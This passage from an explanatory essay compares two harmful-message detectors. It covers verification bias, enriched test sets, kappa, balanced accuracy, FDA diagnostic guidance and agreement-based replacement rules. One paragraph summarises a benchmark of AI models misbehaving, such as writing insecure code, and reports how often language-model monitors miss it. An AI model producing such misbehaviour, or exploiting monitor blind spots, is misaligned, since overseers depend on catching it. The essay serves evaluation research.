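Each labeled message represents a certain number of messages in its cell, so multiplying the number of harmful labels by that number estimates how many harmful messages the cell contains. A catches an estimated 270 + 616 = 886 harmful messages and B catches 270 + 25 = 295, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Without the multiplication, B would seem almost as good as A, since A caught 205 of the 206 harmful messages among the 600 labeled and B caught 184. That would be misleading because the sample contains most of the messages that both detectors flag but under 4% of those that only A flags, which include the harmful messages that A catches and B misses.

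The ratio is correct even though nobody knows the total number of harmful messages. Each detector's sensitivity is its catches divided by that same total, so the total cancels. The same applies to false alarms, estimated from the sample at about 5,000 for each detector.

Medical researchers use this design when they can't justify an invasive examination for people who test negative. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compares a new way of staining cervical cells with two existing tests, the Pap test and an HPV test. Only women with at least one positive result had the definitive examination, and the analysis used ratios of true-positive and false-positive fractions. The researchers calculated that they still needed more than 25,500 women to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. They assumed that 0.8% of the women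 had the disease and that 75% attended the follow-up, which would yield only about 150 confirmed cases.

The 600 labels leave some uncertainty too. In about 95% of such samples, the estimated ratio for A and B would fall between roughly 2.2 and 4.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the messages that only A flags, because each label there stands for 28 messages. Moving 150 labels from the messages that both flag to the messages that only A flags would narrow the range to about 2.3 to 3.9. Either range shows that A catches much more than B.

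### The cell that both detectors pass

Calculating the sensitivities themselves, 90% and 30%, requires the total number of harmful messages, including the 70 that both detectors missed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* that nobody can identify the disease rate among people who are negative on both tests without further assumptions. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* illustrates this with 82 hypothetical patients who have two kinds of scan for lung cancer. The 61 with at least one positive scan have a biopsy, but the other 21 don't, so the true and false positive fractions can't be estimated.

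Assuming that the unchecked group contains no cases can inflate a detector's estimated sensitivity. The cervical study did something close to this, on the grounds that disease is very unlikely in a woman who is negative on three tests. Harm is also very unlikely in a message that both A and B pass, at about 1 in 14,000, but there are so many of these messages that they contain 7% of all the harm. Assuming that they contain none would raise A's estimated sensitivity from 90% to 97%.

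Random labelling of this cell is slow. With one harmful message in about 14,000, an operator needs about 42,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding even one, which takes 350 hours at 30 seconds per message. A typical sample of this size contains three harmful messages. That gives the right estimate of about 70 joint misses, but the interval runs from about 15 to 207, so A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 95%. If the operator finds no harmful messages, they can claim with 95% confidence only that there are no more than about 70 joint misses.

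The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If labelers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless messages harmful, 42,000 labels will produce about 210 false positives and three true positives. A second labeler should therefore check every message in this cell that the first calls harmful.

Splitting the cell by score can reduce the number of labels needed to find a joint miss. Suppose that the 20,000 passed messages with the highest scores contain 50 of the 70 joint misses. Labeling about 1,200 messages from that group would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The other 20 misses would still be scattered among 969,000 messages, and would probably include any politely worded threat that both detectors score near zero.

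A few labels from this cell are of little use unless the labeled cases are chosen at random. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, apply Begg and Greenes's weighting method to prostate cancer screening. For each combination of test results, the method assumes that unexamined patients have cancer at the same rate as examined ones. Of 403 men with complete results, 221 were negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy. Depending on his result, the formula can only return 0 or 220 cancers for the other 220. He also wasn't chosen at random, because separate software had found a suspicious area on his scan. Day and colleagues note that the method doesn't hold without biopsies of men who test negative, and they cite a recommendation to examine a random share of such patients.

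### Test sets with added harm

Researchers often avoid searching for rare harm by building a test set that contains plenty of it, as Hu did for *Safety-Flag*. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models, such as writing insecure code, with 1,505 benign responses to the same tasks. It tested 22 language models as monitors and reported miss rates and false alarm rates separately. Miss rates for most of the open-source models ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

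Enriched sets are good for measuring sensitivity. If A catches 450 of 500 harmful messages, the interval for its sensitivity is 87% to 92%. Finding 500 harmful messages in the example pair's live traffic would require reading about 500,000 messages. An enriched set can also reveal joint misses directly. A and B would both miss about 35 of the 500 if the set's harmful messages resembled those in live traffic.

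They are less useful for measuring low false positive rates. On 500 harmless messages, A would raise two or three false alarms. Three would give an interval of 0.2% to 1.7%, or 2,000 to 17,000 false alarms per million live messages. The benign responses in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are also probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, since each answers a task that another response handled badly. Ordinary traffic is a better source for this figure because nearly all of it is harmless, so a detector's false positive rate can't be much higher than its flag rate there.

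A kappa measured on an enriched set doesn't carry over to live traffic. In Hu's check of 150 labels, about half of them harmful, the two language-model judges agreed with a kappa of 0.92, which in a balanced set means they disagreed on about 4% of items. If they also disagreed on 4% of harmful and 4% of harmless messages in live traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, and were both right about the rest, kappa would be only 0.03. Real judges would probably do better, but we can't work out how much better from the 0.92.

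Sensitivity can also change when the mix of cases changes. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* compares a deep-learning system with human graders at two rounds of screening for an eye disease. Fewer people had the disease in the second round. The graders' sensitivity fell from 74% to 57% and the system's from 95% to 90%, while the graders' overall accuracy stayed at 96%. One likely reason is that the first round had already found the obvious cases. A detector's sensitivity could fall in a similar way if the service first filtered out the blatant messages.

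### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that there is no reason to calculate agreement once true labels exist. They make this case for language-model judges that measure how often different models break a policy. They object that kappa and alpha measure consistency between two sources of labels, while the person choosing a judge wants accuracy. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known.

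Their alternative follows from the way a judge distorts a measurement. If one model really breaks the policy more often than another, the judge will report a difference of

measured difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference.

The factor in brackets is the measure that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts, now usually called Youden's J. Collot and colleagues convert it to a more familiar scale:

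balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

A scores 0.95, B scores 0.65 and the null detector scores 0.50, at any prevalence.

In one of their real comparisons, 83 of 1,000 items were violations. The first judge caught 76% of them and passed 85% of the acceptable items, and the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and higher kappa against the true labels, which works out as 0.42 to 0.38, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation didn't include kappa or alpha, so the case against those rests on the argument alone.

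The argument is convincing for choosing between judges with moderate error rates but weaker for rare harm. A noisier detector that catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.950, slightly above A's 0.948. In a million messages, it would catch 50 more harmful ones than A but raise about 45,000 more false alarms, which few operators would consider an improvement.

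The noisier detector would also be worse for comparing models, which is the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind. False alarms add random variation to a measured rate, which balanced accuracy doesn't take into account. At a prevalence of about 0.1%, the noisier detector would need roughly eight times as many messages as A to measure the same difference between two models with the same precision. In the main simulation, violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%, and false positive rates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it provides little evidence about detectors that rarely flag anything. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the separate error rates, and acknowledge that a safety team may care more about catching violations.

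The other difficulty is getting the labels. Collot and colleagues say that examples of rare behaviour such as safety violations are costly to collect, though in their simulations further labels helped little after the first 1,000 to 2,000. People may also disagree on the labels, as the clinicians who reviewed OpenAI's responses did. If a team settles this by treating another language model's verdicts as the truth, "balanced accuracy" measures agreement with that model.

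### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises manufacturers to use the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" only when they compare a test with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing who has the condition. This advice appears in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which isn't legally binding.

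If a reference standard exists but is too expensive to use on everyone, the FDA suggests using it on a subset. This could be all the patients on whom two tests disagree and a random sample of those on whom they agree, with suitable weighting. If there is no reference standard and nobody can construct one, the FDA asks for the two-by-two table, a description of the comparison test, and two percentages with confidence intervals:

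- *positive percent agreement*, the share of the comparison test's positives that the new test also calls positive
- *negative percent agreement*, the same share for negatives

The FDA discourages manufacturers from relying only on measures of overall agreement, including kappa. In its example, two new tests each agree with an existing test on 96.5% of 572 people, but the first finds only 68% of the existing test's positives, while the second finds 98%.

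In *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (2016), FDA statistician Biswas gives a starker example. When 20% of people have a condition, a test that catches 85% of them and correctly clears 75% of the others is right 77% of the time. A test that calls 5% of people positive, whether or not they are ill, is also right 77% of the time. Biswas also warns against treating a non-significant McNemar's test as proof that two tests are equivalent. If one test is positive for 19 people and the other for 18 different people, the two never flag the same person, but McNemar's test finds no significant difference between them.

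Positive percent agreement depends on which detector is the standard, so it differs slightly from positive agreement. B flags 5.0% of what A flags, and A flags 5.6% of what B flags. Positive agreement is 5.3%, between the two. The FDA asks manufacturers to state which calculation they used and warns that both percentages change with prevalence. In one of its examples, positive percent agreement falls from 91% to 77% when the share of people with the condition falls from 23% to 7%, although neither test has changed.

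The FDA objects most strongly to a practice called *discrepant resolution*, in which a researcher uses a third test to settle the cases where the first two disagree, corrects the table, and recalculates agreement. This can only raise the figure, because the researcher never checks the cases where the first two tests agree but could both be wrong. In the FDA's example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%.

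The same thing would happen if an operator with an agreement target had people read all 10,600 messages on which A and B disagree and corrected A's verdict wherever it was wrong. That would remove 5,000 of the disagreements and raise agreement from 98.94% to 99.44%. The FDA notes that even replacing the third test with a coin toss would raise agreement. For A and B, a coin toss would raise it to about 99.47%, slightly higher than accurate labels would.

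### What a report should contain

A comparison of two detectors that rarely flag anything should give readers enough to check the result for themselves. These are the entries it needs, with the example pair's figures where they apply:

- **The four counts.** Both flag 295, only A flags 5,600, only B flags 5,000 and both pass 989,105. Readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from these.
- **Both flag rates.** These are 0.59% and 0.53%, and they show how much agreement to expect from chance alone.
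- **The thresholds.** This entry should also cover the detectors' versions, the categories of harm that were switched on, and whether a middle label such as "dual use" counted as a flag.
- **Fallback verdicts, counted apart.** For unclear test results, one option that the FDA suggests is to calculate everything twice, first counting them as positive and then as negative. Suppose again that neither detector can read 20,000 long messages, which include 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A and B then lose 55 of their 295 shared flags, so positive agreement falls from 5.3% to 4.5% if the unread messages count as passes. If they count as flags, it is 80%. A reader who sees both figures will know that the length limit matters more than anything the detectors decided.
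- **Positive agreement with an interval.** This is 5.3%, with an interval of 4.7% to 5.9%.
- **The null detector's score.** The null detector agrees with A on 99.41% of messages, compared with B's 98.94%. The same comparison belongs beside AC1 or PABAK if the report uses them.

If people labelled any messages, the report should also say how they chose those messages, how many they labelled in each cell, and how many of those were harmful. If the report uses a statistical model to estimate joint misses, it should state the model's assumptions. The FDA recommends giving a range of results from several models.

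### A 99% agreement rule

Suppose an operator who uses A will accept a replacement only if it gives the same verdict on at least 99% of messages. The table shows how four candidates would do on the example pair's million messages. One candidate is a new detector, C, which misses only 1% of harmful messages and flags 0.6% of harmless ones, with errors independent of A's.

| Candidate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Raw agreement with A | Positive agreement with A | Accepted? |
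|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Perfect detector | 1,000 | 0 | 99.49% | 26% | Yes |
| Null detector | 0 | 0 | 99.41% | 0% | Yes |
| B | 300 | 4,995 | 98.94% | 5% | No |
| C | 990 | 5,994 | 98.90% | 14% | No |

The operator would accept the null detector, which catches nothing, and reject C, which catches 90 more harmful messages than A. The rule also rejects B, but because of its false alarms rather than the 700 harmful messages it misses. A perfect detector would agree with A less than a tenth of a percentage point more often than the null detector does, because it would disagree with A on every one of A's errors.

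Lowering the limit to 98% would pass all four detectors, and raising it to 99.45% would pass only the perfect one. Replacing raw agreement with positive agreement would at least rank the null detector last, but a perfect detector would still score only 26%, because most of A's flags are false.

The operator wants to know whether the replacement catches as much harm as A without many more false alarms. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* proposes planning studies around that question. A new test should prove better than the existing one, or at least not inferior to it, and the confidence interval for their relative accuracy should determine the study's size.

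For detectors, such a rule might require the candidate to catch at least 95% as many harmful messages as A and raise at most 125% as many false alarms. The perfect detector and C meet both conditions. B fails because it catches only a third as many harmful messages as A, and the null detector fails because it catches none. The operator can estimate both ratios by labeling a sample of the flagged messages from each cell, without labeling any that both detectors pass.

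The entire interval should satisfy the rule, which affects how many labels the operator needs. With 200 labels from each cell where A and C disagree, the lower limit for C's catches would typically be around 93% of A's, which is too low. With 1,000 from each, it would be slightly above 100%. Rejecting the null detector takes far fewer labels, because about 30 of 200 messages randomly sampled from those A flags would be harmful, and the null detector would have passed them all.
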